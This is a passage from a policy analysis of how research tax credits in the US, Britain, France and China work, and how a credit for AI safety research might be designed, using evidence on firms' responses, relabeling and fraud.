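AI developers also spend their research money differently from the firms in Rao's sample. Wages made up two-thirds of those firms' qualified research spending and supplies another 19%, and both rose strongly when the credit became more generous. Rental payments made up less than 1% and showed no measurable response. This category includes payments for rented computers, which may be the largest research cost for a developer that rents its chips. Because the category was so small in the 1980s, we can't infer much from it about how a developer would respond today, in either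 direction.

The credit may also affect which kinds of research firms fund. For a small group of firms, Rao compared spending that qualified for the credit with total research spending. About 37% qualified, and that share rose sharply when the credit became more generous. Rao infers that the government tends to get the kind of research it subsidizes. If so, a safety credit might move money toward safety even if total research spending barely changed. But firms could also have raised the share by relabeling other research as qualifying, and with only 203 observations, Rao calls the pattern suggestive.

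### Which safety work already qualifies

Section 41 of the tax code, which contains the credit, has a four-part test for research:

- The costs must be research costs that the firm could deduct under the separate rules for research expenses.
- The work must seek information that is technological in nature, which includes computer science.
- The firm must intend to use the results in a new or improved product, process, technique or piece of software, either for sale or in its own business.
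- Substantially all of the work, which Treasury rules set at 80%, must be part of a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

Much alignment research should qualify for the credit. A developer that tries several ways of training a model not to deceive its users, and measures which works best, is experimenting to make a product more reliable. It can claim the wages of researchers in the United States and the cost of renting computers for the experiments. It can also claim these costs when it trains a model to write better code, as it can under South Korea's credit.

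Interpretability research probably qualifies when a developer plans to use the results on its own models, because techniques that a firm uses in its own business count. For example, researchers separated a Claude model's internal activity into millions of patterns, and their method could help engineers find faults. Research done only out of scientific curiosity might fail the third part of the test, but a company that sells models could usually name a practical use.

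Evaluation is harder to classify, because the law excludes routine testing for quality control and research done after commercial production has begun. Designing a new test for whether a model will sabotage its overseers probably qualifies, because it involves technical uncertainty. Running that test during development to choose between two training methods probably qualifies too. Running the finished test the same way before every release looks much more like routine quality control. Monitoring for misuse after release would probably also fall outside the credit.

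This line fits the purpose of a subsidy fairly well, because developers have commercial reasons to run routine checks anyway. It works less well when the public benefits from repeated tests. Running the same test on every model is routine, but it may be the only way to notice that a dangerous ability is growing.

The credit also excludes research in the social sciences. A study of why lonely teenagers come to depend on a chatbot would probably not count, and neither would most research on how to govern AI. Raising the credit rate would therefore not help several items on the list from Americans for Responsible Innovation, including governance and parts of human-AI collaboration. Congress would have to write a new definition of eligible research to cover them.

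The credit also excludes research that someone else funds, so a developer can't claim it on the part of a project that a government grant covers. If a developer hires an outside firm and must pay whether or not the work succeeds, the developer claims the credit instead of the contractor, but can generally count only 65% of the payment. A $1 million contract for an independent evaluation of a model thus counts as $650,000, while $1 million in wages for the company's own evaluators counts in full. This favors in-house safety testing, even though independence is part of what makes a test valuable.

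Finally, the research must take place in the United States. An American company earns no credit for the work of a safety team in London, however useful the findings are to Americans. The rule also raises trade law questions.

### Reporting projects on Form 6765

Firms claim the credit on Form 6765, which for decades required little more than totals for wages, supplies and other costs. The IRS has since added a section on "business components," its term for the products, processes or software that the research was meant to improve. A firm completing it must list the components that make up 80% of its qualified spending, up to 50 components. It must also describe what it was trying to discover and divide the costs of each component among wages, supplies, computer rental and contractors. The IRS made the section optional for 2024 and 2025 and scheduled it to become mandatory for tax years beginning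 in 2026, with exceptions for small claims.

The new section gives the IRS a record of what the money was for, which a safety credit would require, but that record would not be enough by itself. A developer may treat a whole model as one component, which could combine billions of dollars spent on making the model more capable with the much smaller cost of making it safe. To pay a higher rate for safety, the IRS would have to ask companies to divide the spending within each model. Companies would need records to support that division, such as logs of computing jobs and researchers' time.

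One advantage of the form is that firms already fill it in. If a developer described a training run as an improvement in coding ability on one line and as alignment research on another, an IRS auditor could compare the two descriptions.

### The separate credit for energy research

Congress has already given energy research its own credit within section 41, in addition to the ordinary one. A firm can claim 20% of what it pays an energy research consortium for energy research, according to the text reproduced in OpenJurist's *26 USC 41*. This credit has no base amount, so it applies from the first dollar the firm pays.

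To qualify, a consortium must be a tax-exempt organization that exists mainly to do energy research, or to do it in the public interest. At least five unrelated parties must pay for its research in a given year, and none may contribute more than half of the money. Payments to universities, federal laboratories and certain small businesses for energy research count in full toward the ordinary credit, instead of at the usual 65%.

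A similar rule for AI safety would need only a few lines of new law. A developer that paid $10 million to a safety consortium would receive a $2 million credit, compared with a net benefit of about $820,000 if it spent the same amount on more research of its own under the simplified credit. The difference would encourage developers to fund research jointly and outside their own companies. Companies that share the cost of a project also have less reason to keep the results from one another.

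The consortium rule also reduces the opportunity for relabeling. A developer could not easily pass off the cost of training its next model as a payment to an independent nonprofit with four other funders. But outside researchers often need access to a developer's most advanced systems, and a tax credit for donations can't make the developer grant it. The credit would also reward companies for contributions they already make, because it has no base.

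Energy research was in one respect an easier category to create than AI safety research would be. The law barely defines the term, beyond requiring that the work meet the general definition of qualified research, and eligibility depends mostly on the consortium's purpose. An AI safety consortium would need a clearer purpose, because a group that made models more reliable for paying customers could reasonably call its work safety research.

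### Deducting research costs

From 2022 to 2024, firms had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored the immediate deduction in a new section of the tax code, 174A, starting with tax years that began in 2025. The section covers software development, and so most of what an AI developer does in the United States.

With a 21% tax rate and again a 10% discount rate, the five-year rule had cut the value of the deduction from 21 cents per dollar of research to about 16.7 cents. Ending the rule was worth about 4.3 cents per dollar, as much as the net incentive from the original research credit, and firms get it without increasing their research. The deduction for foreign research must still be spread over 15 years, which lowers its value to about 11 cents.

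The law also makes a firm reduce its deduction by the amount of its research credit, which lowers the 8.2 cents in the table to about 6.5. So a profitable developer that uses the simplified credit pays about 73 cents after tax for an extra dollar of qualified research. A new safety credit would lower that cost further, unless Congress barred firms from claiming both credits for the same work.

### What a credit is worth to a firm that owes no tax

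The calculations so far assume that the firm can use its tax breaks right away, but the research credit is nonrefundable. A firm that owes too little tax can apply the unused credit to the previous year's tax or carry it forward for up to 20 years, and can deduct whatever is left in the 21st year, according to The Tax Adviser. Even a profitable firm generally can't use business credits to cancel more than about three-quarters of its tax.

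*Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States* (Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) measures what this delay costs. The researchers, who work for Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, used the tax returns of corporations that did research in 2012–2016 to track when each firm claimed the deductions and credits from a given year's research. For firms that still had unused deductions or credits in 2017, they projected later use.

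Firms used 97% of the value of their research deductions in the first year, but only 56% of the value of their credits. The average firm earned 41 cents in tax benefits per dollar of research, mostly from the deduction at the 35% tax rate of the time. After allowing for delays in using them, these benefits were worth 36 cents to the average firm, 27 cents to the average loss-making firm, and 23 cents to the average loss-making firm that was also young and small.

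Old losses are a large part of the reason, because a firm that returns to profit must use its oldest losses first, and these may leave little tax for the credits to cancel. It must also use old credits before new ones. Among firms that carried forward both deductions and credits, Pecoraro and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of the new credits would be used before they expired. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the study included only firms that filed returns every year from 2010 to 2017 and so missed many that were new or failed.

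Delay also changes the value of a credit whose base moves with past spending. Suppose a developer owes no tax for five years and then uses all of its saved credits at once. An extra dollar of research today adds 14 cents to this year's simplified credit and reduces the next three years' credits by a total of 7 cents. The developer receives the remaining 7 cents in five years, which is worth 4.3 cents today at a 10% discount rate. Under the 1981 rule, it would have received nothing for the extra dollar, because a 25-cent gain and a 25-cent loss would have canceled out when it used the credits together.

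Anthropic may be close to leaving this group. Its prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. About $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into shares, which would not normally reduce taxable income. The operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier, and the business generated $3.9 billion in cash. The company also reported an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, but this excludes share-based pay, much of which companies can eventually deduct.

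None of these figures is taxable income, so this example of what a return to profit might mean is invented. Suppose a developer has a taxable profit of $5 billion and large losses from earlier years. Current law lets it use those losses to cancel up to 80% of the profit, leaving $1 billion taxed at 21%. Research credits can cancel roughly $158 million of the resulting $210 million tax. If this is the developer whose rapid growth earned it a simplified credit of $957 million, it must carry about $800 million into later years, when it will also earn new credits.

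OpenAI was much further from owing tax in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives its reported operating loss as $20.92 billion, on revenue of $13.07 billion. If its loss for tax purposes was similar, it could offset 80% of the company's next $26 billion of profit. Google and Meta, which earn large profits from advertising, can use research credits much sooner. An ordinary safety credit would therefore be worth most to developers with another profitable business, regardless of who did the best safety research.

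Congress has made an exception for very small companies. A firm with less than $5 million in annual receipts, and no receipts from before the last five years, can use part of its research credit to reduce payroll taxes, which it owes even when it makes a loss. The limit is now $500,000 a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §41*. This could help a startup that sells evaluation tools, but not a frontier developer. A nonprofit research group normally has no use for the income tax credit.

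Making the credit refundable would remove the delay. Pecoraro and colleagues find that this would change incentives most for young, small firms, but that most of the money would go to larger loss-making firms, which hold most of the unused credits. That is a reason to hesitate about refunds in a general research subsidy, but a reason to favor them in a safety credit, which is partly aimed at large developers with losses.

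Sending checks to companies like Anthropic would still be awkward to defend. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion of it. But if the credit is meant to influence a company's next choice between projects, as Arbel argues, it will do little when the company may not get the money until 2031.

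## British and French research reliefs: paying for all spending

Britain and France subsidize all of a firm's eligible research, whether or not its spending has grown. Britain has done so since it introduced its relief in 2000. France began with a credit for increases in spending, like the American one, and switched to covering all spending in 2008. Paying for all spending avoids having to set a baseline from which to measure increases, but it gives firms more money for research they would have done anyway.

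### From an extra deduction to a credit

Britain's relief began by letting small and medium-sized firms deduct 150% of their research costs from taxable profit, instead of the usual 100%. A firm that made a loss could exchange the deduction for cash, which most American firms still can't do with the research credit. In 2002, large companies got a smaller extra deduction of 25%, without the cash option.

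In 2008 the government raised the extra deduction to 75% for small firms and 30% for large ones. At the 28% tax rate of the time, each pound spent on research saved a profitable small firm 21 pence more in tax than a pound of ordinary expenses would have, and saved a large firm 8.4 pence more.

Large companies later moved to a credit, and since April 2024 most firms of every size have claimed a single "merged" credit of 20%. The credit counts as taxable income, so at Britain's 25% tax rate a firm keeps 15 pence per pound of research. The *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) of HMRC, Britain's tax authority, gives the 20% rate and the terms of a separate scheme for loss-making small firms that spend heavily on research. Such a firm can deduct 186% of its research costs and exchange the resulting loss for cash at a rate of 14.5%, or about 27 pence per pound of research. Eligible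 costs now include data and cloud computing, which make up much of what an AI developer spends.

### Why France stopped paying only for increases

France's original credit, which was based on increases in a firm's research spending, cost an average of €465 million a year from 1994 to 2003, according to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Crédit d'impôt recherche* (2021). In 2004 the government added a second part based on total research spending, and the cost doubled to €930 million. The 2008 reform dropped the part based on increases.

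The reform made the credit larger and simpler and removed its cap, as the researchers' union SNCS explained in *Presentation du CIR* (2009). A firm received 30% of its first €100 million of research spending and 5% of anything above that. First-time claimants received 50% in their first year and 40% in their second. The credit cost €4.2 billion in 2008, two and a half times as much as the year before, according to SNCS (2010).

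The trade association France Biotech warned that the new formula favored large firms with steady budgets and could penalize young ones whose research was growing fast. The young firms had gained the most from the old formula, which rewarded growth.

The two rates limit what France pays its largest companies, but they also give those companies little incentive to do more research. A firm that spends €1 billion on research receives €75 million. Of this, €30 million is for the first €100 million, which such a firm would almost certainly have spent anyway. An extra euro of research earns it only 5 cents.

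### A natural experiment at €86 million

Britain's 2008 changes also roughly doubled the size limits for the small-firm terms, from €43 million to €86 million in assets and from 249 to 499 employees. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, used the new asset limit to measure the effect of the better terms.

The study compared firms with assets just below €86 million to firms just above. The two groups should have been much alike, except that firms below the threshold were more likely to qualify for the tax relief, so a sudden difference between them after 2008 probably came from the relief. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

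The comparison works only if firms couldn't choose which side of the limit they were on. The government announced the starting date about two weeks in advance, but a 2007 law had already set out the change. The researchers therefore sorted firms by their 2007 assets and checked that there was no unusual cluster of firms just below the limit that year. No other program used the same limit, so another subsidy could not explain a jump at that point. The main sample contained 5,744 firms with assets between €61 million and €111 million.

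Most of these firms did no research, so the averages are small. From 2009 to 2011, firms just below the limit spent about £63,000 a year more on research than firms just above it, compared with an average of about £74,000 before the change. From 2009 to 2013, they also filed 0.052 more patents a year, compared with an earlier average of 0.066. The gap in patents opened only after the change and lasted until the data ended in 2015.

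These figures understate the effect on firms that got the better terms. Eligibility also depended on sales, employees and ownership, so having assets below the limit raised a firm's chance of qualifying by only about 35 percentage points. Dividing 0.052 by 0.353 gives an effect of about 0.15 patents a year, enough to triple the earlier average. The researchers calculate that the better terms cut the user cost of research by about a quarter, and that a 1% cut raised research by about 4%. They can rule out a response below 1.4% at the usual level of statistical confidence.

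The extra patents suggest that firms did more than relabel old spending. Firms did not need patents to claim the relief, so relabeling gave them no reason to file more. The extra patents also did not look trivial, since firms filed more at the expensive American, European and Japanese patent offices, and more of the kind that later inventors cite heavily.

The researchers also tested for spillovers by pairing each firm near the limit with firms that patented in the same field and had similar patents. Across all fields, they found no clear effect on these technological neighbors. In fields with up to 200 firms, though, a firm filed more patents if its neighbor was just below the limit. A firm's additional research increased a neighbor's patents by between a fifth and two-fifths as much as it increased the firm's own, depending on the calculation. The researchers had expected to detect spillovers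 only in small fields, where one firm's work can make a noticeable difference to the others.

A response of 4% is high, since most studies find between 1% and 2%. Irem Guceri and Li Liu studied the same reform by comparing changes over time among firms that did research, and found about 1.6%. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues made a similar comparison for patents and got half their main estimate. They think the recession of 2008–2009 distorted this result by hurting smaller firms more. When they allowed for this, the estimate rose almost to the main one.

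### Would a giant respond the same way?

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues warn against applying their result to firms of every size. The relief clearly increased patents only in industries where firms tend to hold little cash relative to their capital. Such a firm may have a good project and no way to pay for it, because a bank can't take researchers as collateral. The published version, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), concludes that these firms account for the large effects. A tax credit can remove a funding obstacle for a smaller firm, but Anthropic isn't short of money, so a credit might make safety research only a little more attractive to it.

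The 2022 paper estimates that each pound of relief led to £1.90 of research at large firms, £2.90 at small firms that took cash, and £3.90 at small firms that used the deduction. But the researchers didn't measure the response of large firms. They assumed it was 1.4%, the lowest response that their data on smaller firms allowed. If large firms respond less than that, the £1.90 is too high. The overall ratio is also uncertain, because the paper puts it at 1.3 in one place and about 2 in another, while its annual totals (£962 million of relief and £2.25 billion of research) imply 2.3.

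Large companies get most of the money in France. *R&D tax credits, innovative activity and the targeting approach*, by Gjymshana and colleagues, reports that small and medium-sized firms are 86% of claimants but receive only 30% of the support. It also cites a statistical review by Castellacci and Lie, which found that research credits have a stronger effect on smaller firms on average. A French evaluation in 2013 likewise found large firms less responsive.

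In 2010 a parliamentary committee concluded that the French credit gave many large groups a windfall. Bousquet, in *Question écrite n° 88040*, put this finding to the research minister and complained that large firms now paid much less for research without doing more of it. Small and medium-sized firms' share of the credit fell from about 35% to 31% in the first year of the reform, but the amount they received rose from €591 million to about €1.3 billion because the whole credit had grown.

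In *Évaluation d'impact de la réforme 2008 du crédit impôt recherche*, Bozio, Cottet and Py (2019) tried to determine which firms did more research because of the credit, but cautioned that all their methods rested on fairly strong assumptions. The reform changed the credit for every firm at once, so France had no equivalent of the €86 million line. They did establish that the credit goes mainly to firms with several years of research behind them, while the public investment bank Bpifrance supports younger and smaller ones.

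Some French legislators have proposed less generous terms for large companies because they suspect windfalls. An Assemblée nationale amendment would have ended cash refunds on research from 2025 onward for companies with more than 5,000 employees and either €1.5 billion in sales or €2 billion in assets. These companies could have used the credit only against tax they owed, as in the United States.

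### What Britain loses to error and fraud

For years HMRC underestimated how much research relief went to firms that weren't entitled to it. It originally estimated £338 million for 2020–21, but raised the figure to £1.13 billion after it began checking claims at random, as TaxWatch reported in *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023). The estimated error rate in the small-firm scheme rose from 5.5% to 24.4%.

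Ordinary audits are a poor guide to the total, because officials choose claims that look suspicious and don't know what they missed among the rest. For the random inquiries, HMRC inspects a representative sample of claims from small and medium-sized firms in detail and scales up the results. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) reports that in 2021–22 about half of these claims were at least partly wrong and 30% were entirely wrong.

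Most of this was probably not deliberate, since HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of the claims in its first round of inquiries. In an invented but typical example from HMRC, an adviser persuades a restaurant to claim for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000, pays the adviser £1,600, and a year later has to return the full £4,000 with interest.

| Year | Estimated error and fraud | Share of all research relief | Share of small-firm relief |
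|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | £1.13 billion | 16.7% | 24.4% |
| 2021–22 | £1.3 billion | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| 2022–23 | £759 million | 9.9% | 14.7% |
| 2023–24 | £493 million | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| 2024–25 (projection) | £442 million | 5.3% | 11.0% |
| 2025–26 (projection) | £475 million | 5.3% | 11.0% |

The figures for different years are not fully comparable. HMRC changed its accounting method for 2022–23, according to the consultancy ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025*. For 2023–24, experienced staff reviewed a random sample of claims from large businesses for the first time. HMRC had previously relied on assumptions for these claims. The estimate for that year also has a wide range, from 3.8% to 11.1%.

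Still, the fall since 2021–22 is too large to dismiss, and it followed several changes to the claims process. In August 2023 HMRC began to require a digital form describing the research and naming the company officer responsible and any adviser who helped with the claim. Until then, about half of claimants had sent no supporting information. HMRC also required advance notice of claims for accounting periods starting in April 2023 or later. It later stopped most advisers from collecting the money for clients, because more than 90% of the claims that were or appeared fraudulent had used someone else's bank account.

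The effect of the forms and the advance notice is hard to isolate. HMRC had also increased its research compliance staff from about 100 to more than 500, and it checked 17% of claims in 2023–24, up from 10% a year earlier. The error rate fell most steeply in 2022–23, before advance notice applied and when only claims filed late needed the new form. In the small-firm scheme, the further fall in 2023–24 could be due to chance. HMRC has only projections for later years, although its projections for 2022–23 and 2023–24 were both too pessimistic.

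The number of claims from small and medium-sized firms fell by 23% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. The value of claims fell especially far in the arts and in hotels and restaurants, where HMRC wouldn't expect much research. Claims under £20,000 also fell sharply. These falls help to reconcile the error estimates with the patent study, because the firms near the €86 million limit were much bigger than the typical restaurant with a doubtful claim. Those bigger firms could have done real research under a scheme that many smaller firms misused.

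Stricter checks have also hurt honest firms. TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?* reports that the average check took 246 days in 2023–24, and that tribunals have since found that HMRC wrongly refused some valid claims. The National Audit Office reported that Britain's chief public auditor again qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts for 2025–26 because the losses remain so large.

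Errors are much rarer among large firms. HMRC projects a rate of 1.3% for large businesses in 2025–26, which suggests that a frontier AI developer would seldom claim for something that wasn't research. A safety credit would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to decide which of a developer's genuine research projects were about safety. Random inquiries could help there too, but because there are so few large developers, the tax authority would do better to sample projects or computing jobs than whole companies.

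### The price of paying for everything

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research and would spend 20% more if the price fell by 20%. This example ignores other taxes.

A 20% volume-based credit raises the developer's spending from $100 million to $120 million and costs the government 20% of the total, or $24 million. The government gets about 83 cents of new research for each dollar it pays. A 20% credit on only the spending above a fixed base of $100 million produces the same increase, because an extra dollar of research still costs the developer 80 cents. This credit costs the government $4 million, so each dollar produces $5 of new research.

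The advantage of the incremental credit depends on how strongly the developer responds. The next table applies four responses to the same 20% price cut: Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen's short-run estimate from their cross-country comparison, the response in the example, Guceri and Liu's estimate, and the result from the €86 million line.

| Rise in research when the price falls 1% | New research | Cost of volume credit | New research per dollar of volume credit | Cost of incremental credit |
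|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | $2.8 million | $20.6 million | $0.14 | $0.6 million |
| 1% | $20 million | $24 million | $0.83 | $4 million |
| 1.6% | $32 million | $26.4 million | $1.21 | $6.4 million |
| 4% | $80 million | $36 million | $2.22 | $16 million |

The volume credit buys a dollar of new research per dollar of subsidy only if the response is at least 1.25%. The incremental credit buys $5 in every row, since the government pays 20 cents for each new dollar of research and nothing for the rest. If a large developer barely responds, the incremental credit adds little research and costs little, while the volume credit still pays the developer $20 million for research it would have done anyway.

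### Where a fixed base fails

All of this assumes the government knows the developer would have spent exactly $100 million. Suppose the base is $100 million but the developer's safety budget was going to double every year anyway. After three years it would have reached $800 million without a credit, and the credit raises it to $960 million. The government then pays $172 million for $160 million of new research, which is nearly as bad a bargain as the volume credit. If the base were instead set too high, at $130 million, the first $30 million of additional research would earn nothing, so the developer would probably stay at $100 million.

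Raising the base as the developer's own safety spending grows would bring back the flaw of the original US credit, which penalized firms later for doing more research now. The government could instead set the base as a fixed share of the developer's total research spending, so that it grows with the company. If safety made up 6% of that spending when the credit began, the government could pay 20% of any safety spending above 6% of the current total. An extra dollar of safety research would still earn 18.8 cents, and an extra dollar of capability research would reduce the credit by 1.2 cents.

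Either method needs a trustworthy figure for past safety spending, and no developer has an audited one. A developer that expected the credit would gain by understating it. If it classified $20 million of safety work as general engineering in the base year and then classified it correctly afterward, it would collect an extra $4 million a year for as long as that base year applied.

A new company has no past spending, so its base is zero and it in effect gets a volume credit. That may be acceptable while the company is small. But an established developer could move its safety team into a new subsidiary and claim the same treatment, so the law would have to treat companies under common ownership as one. France's higher rates for first-time claimants would need the same rule.

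A fixed base also gives a developer that is cutting back no incentive to keep spending on safety. If its safety budget falls from $100 million to $70 million, it loses no credit, because it wasn't receiving any. It would have to restore the $30 million before another dollar earned anything. Under the volume credit, the same cut would cost it $6 million. This is a serious weakness in a safety credit, because a developer that is short of money or chips may be tempted to cut safety research first.

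Finally, a developer can move spending from one year to another. If it had planned to spend $100 million in each of two years, it could instead spend $50 million in the first and $150 million in the second, and collect $10 million without doing any additional research. Computing costs are fairly easy to shift, since a company can postpone a large experiment by a few months. Newly eligible British firms had a similar reason to delay research until August 2008, so Dechezleprêtre and colleagues left 2008 out of their main measure of the results.

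The government could prevent this by comparing total spending over several years with the total base for those years. It could also charge developers 20 cents for every dollar they spent below the base. The developer in the last example would then pay $10 million in the first year and get it back in the second. The charge would also discourage cuts, but it would have to be compulsory, because developers planning to cut their safety budgets would not volunteer for it.

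From 2004 to 2007, France rewarded both total research spending and increases in it. A safety credit could adopt this milder solution by paying 5% of all spending and another 15% of spending above the base. In the original example, it would cost $9 million for the same $20 million of new research, and a developer that cut its budget would lose 5 cents of credit for each dollar it cut. The credit would still need a reliable base, but an error in the base would affect only part of the payment.

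## China's high-tech tax cut: measuring relabeled spending

China cuts a company's tax rate on all of its profits once the company reports enough research spending. Because the full cut starts at a single threshold, economists could look for companies that reported just enough to qualify, and then check whether the research was real. British officials, by contrast, had to inspect claims one by one to find errors.

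### A tax cut with a threshold

The program, known as InnoCom, certifies companies as high-tech enterprises, which pay 15% tax on their profits instead of 25%. *Measures for the Administration of High-tech Enterprise Accreditation* (Ministry of Science and Technology, Ministry of Finance and State Taxation Administration, 2024) sets out the current rules, which took effect in 2016. Over the previous three years, a company must have spent a minimum share of its sales on research: 5% if it sells up to 50 million yuan a year, 4% if up to 200 million, and 3% if more. At least 10% of its staff must work on research or related technical work, and high-tech products must bring in at least 60% of its revenue. The certificate lasts three years.

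A company with sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 100 million and research spending of 29 million, or 2.9% of sales, owes 25 million yuan in tax. If it reports another 1 million of research, it reaches 3% and owes about 15 million, a saving of about 10 million a year. Economists call this sudden drop in tax a notch. Any research beyond 3% saves the company nothing more under the program.

The company could spend the extra 1 million yuan on research or move 1 million yuan of office costs into its research accounts, which costs nothing unless someone finds out. For a company that spends only 20 million yuan on research, another 10 million yuan of research would use up a full year's tax saving, but relabeling part of the difference could make the threshold worth reaching.

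### Counting companies at the threshold

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses tax returns from 2008 to 2011 for about 300,000 manufacturers a year, 8% of which reported any research. The thresholds were then 6% of sales for small companies, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones.

Few companies are very research-intensive, so without the program, the number of companies should fall smoothly as research rises as a share of sales. Instead, the researchers found a spike at 6% among small companies, 4% among medium ones and 3% among large ones. No group had a spike at another group's threshold. In 2006–2007, when the threshold was 5% for all companies, the only spike was at 5%. Before 2008, large foreign-owned companies already paid low taxes and showed no clear spike. After a reform ended their special rates, they bunched at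 3% too.

To measure how much the program raised reported research, Chen and colleagues sorted companies into narrow bins and fitted this curve:

c_j = β₀ + β₁d_j + β₂d_j² + … + β_p d_j^p + γ_j

Here c_j is the number of companies in bin j, and d_j is their research spending as a share of sales. The term γ_j is the gap between the actual number and the smooth curve, and it applies only within a range around the threshold. Companies outside that range determine the curve, which estimates how many companies each bin inside the range would have had without the program. The range has to be wide enough for the number of companies missing below the threshold to equal the surplus above it.

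By this method, the program raised reported research in 2011 by about 25% among large companies in the range, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones. The 17% estimate is imprecise, but the 2009 data gave the same figure with a much smaller margin of error. About half of the large companies that could have moved up to the threshold stayed below it, as did about 80% of the small ones, probably because they couldn't meet the program's other conditions or didn't think the paperwork was worth it.

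### How much of the research was real

Chinese accounting rules treat research as an administrative expense, alongside office equipment, business travel and managers' pay. A company can therefore relabel other administrative costs as research without faking an invoice. Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the thresholds. For large companies, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to report. It was 1.3% of sales for medium companies and 1.4% for small ones.

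The researchers found no sign that companies understated their sales to raise the ratio. Sales are harder to fake because the tax authority also has the customers' invoices.

The drop in administrative expenses could have innocent causes. A company applying for the program might notice research it had been recording as overhead, or cut overhead to pay for more research. Companies also choose whether to apply, so those at the threshold may differ from those below it in other ways.

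Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company weighs the tax cut against the costs of real research, certification and relabeling. The expected penalty for relabeling, per yuan of reported research, is

penalty = (e^(ηδ) − 1) ÷ η,

where δ is the relabeled share of reported research and η sets how quickly the penalty grows. The researchers chose values that made simulated companies behave like the real ones, including the spike and the drop in administrative expenses. Their value for η is about 6.8. At that value, relabeling one more percentage point costs about five times as much for a company that already relabels 24% as for one that relabels nothing. Padding a research budget slightly is cheap, but making up most of it is not.

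The model implies that, on average, 24.2% of the research reported by companies that moved up to the threshold was relabeled. The share ranged from about 4% at the 10th percentile to 42% at the 90th, and was highest for companies with few good research projects available. The result changed little when the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop in administrative expenses did not come from relabeling.

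The 24.2% is a share of all the research these companies reported, so the relabeled share of the *increase* was much larger. The median company raised its real research spending by about 16%. Suppose a company with sales of 1 billion yuan did the same and also relabeled the average share. It would have spent 19.5 million yuan on research without the program. With the program, it spends 22.7 million but reports 30 million. Its reported research rises by 10.5 million yuan, of which only 3.2 million is real. This suggests that about 70% of the reported increase was relabeling, though the estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average.

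Doubling a company's real research raised its productivity, or what it could produce from the same inputs, by about 9%. Taken at face value, the reported figures would have made Chinese research look less productive than it was.

Chen and colleagues also found that if research benefited only the company doing it, the program would make society slightly worse off, almost entirely because of the effort that goes into certification and relabeling. The program would break even if each company's productivity rose by 6.9% when all research-performing companies doubled their research. Other studies estimate that spillover at about 20%, so the program may well have been worthwhile despite the relabeling.

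### Thousands of lost certificates

China has since become much stricter. 陈 (2026), in *超6600家企业被取消高新技术企业资格，释放什么信号*, counted at least 6,649 companies that had lost their high-tech status since the start of 2025, a little over 1% of the more than 500,000 that held it in 2024. One was a fashion group, which lost its status for 2023–2025 (黄 2026, *朗姿股份“高新”资格突遭取消，部分A股公司曾因此事项大额补税*). A coal miner had to pay about 336 million yuan ($50 million) in back taxes and late fees after two subsidiaries lost their high-tech status (Yicai Global 2026, *China's Dayou Energy Drops After Units Lose High-Tech Status*).

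The official notices don't include reasons, and some companies may have lost their status for pollution or because their sales outgrew their research. But Tian Binbin, a tax scholar quoted by 陈, says companies mixed production and administrative costs into research and counted part-time and outsourced workers as research staff. Chen and colleagues inferred much the same behavior from tax returns.

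They did so even though applicants must submit an outside audit of their research spending. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Notice on high-tech enterprise accreditation and management in 2026* (2026) also requires separate accounts for research, a list of technical staff with their jobs, and an explanation of any mismatch with the company's tax returns. The audit requirement is weak because the applicant chooses the auditor. In Beijing, prosecutors had forensic accountants re-examine suspicious audit reports, and 35 companies lost their status, according to Yicai's *多家上市公司被取消高新技术企业资格* (2026). A national campaign that began in July 2026 is meant to simplify certification and improve data sharing and verification among government departments, according to Xinhua's *China launches action to support tech-enterprise innovation* (2026).

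### Evidence from Britain and the United States

A British survey provides a check on reported research that doesn't rely on tax returns. The Office for National Statistics asks companies each year how much they spend on research and how many people they employ to do it. Companies must answer, but their answers are confidential and can't be matched to tax records, so companies gain nothing by exaggerating.

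After Britain extended its small-firm relief in 2008, companies with 250 to 499 employees raised their research spending by 15–20% compared with larger ones. Their research staff grew by 17–19%, and spending per research worker did not clearly change. This is good evidence that the relief paid for more researchers, rather than just raising the pay of existing ones or relabeling old costs. The evidence is not conclusive, because some companies may fill in the survey from their tax records.

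The survey implies that a 1% fall in the user cost of research raised spending by about 0.9–1.2%, less than the 1.6% that Guceri and Liu found from tax returns in *Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D* (2019). The gap may reflect relabeling, but the survey also counts research that doesn't qualify for relief, which would make the percentage increase smaller even if every claim were honest.

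The American evidence is mixed. A 1995 review by the economist Bronwyn Hall found no substantial relabeling in the United States or Australia. *Limits of tax regulation* (2019) finds that companies use ambiguity in the rules to classify indirect costs as research. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the pay of managers who supervise research was the hardest cost for the tax authority to monitor. An AI developer has many such managers, and some of them oversee both safety and capability work.

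### What relabeling does to a credit

Chen and colleagues used their model to compare InnoCom with a 20% credit for increases in research spending, similar to the American one. The credit cost far less per unit of real research if companies relabeled nothing, but more if they relabeled as much as they did under InnoCom. The two policies cost the same when companies relabeled about 14% of the research spending they reported.

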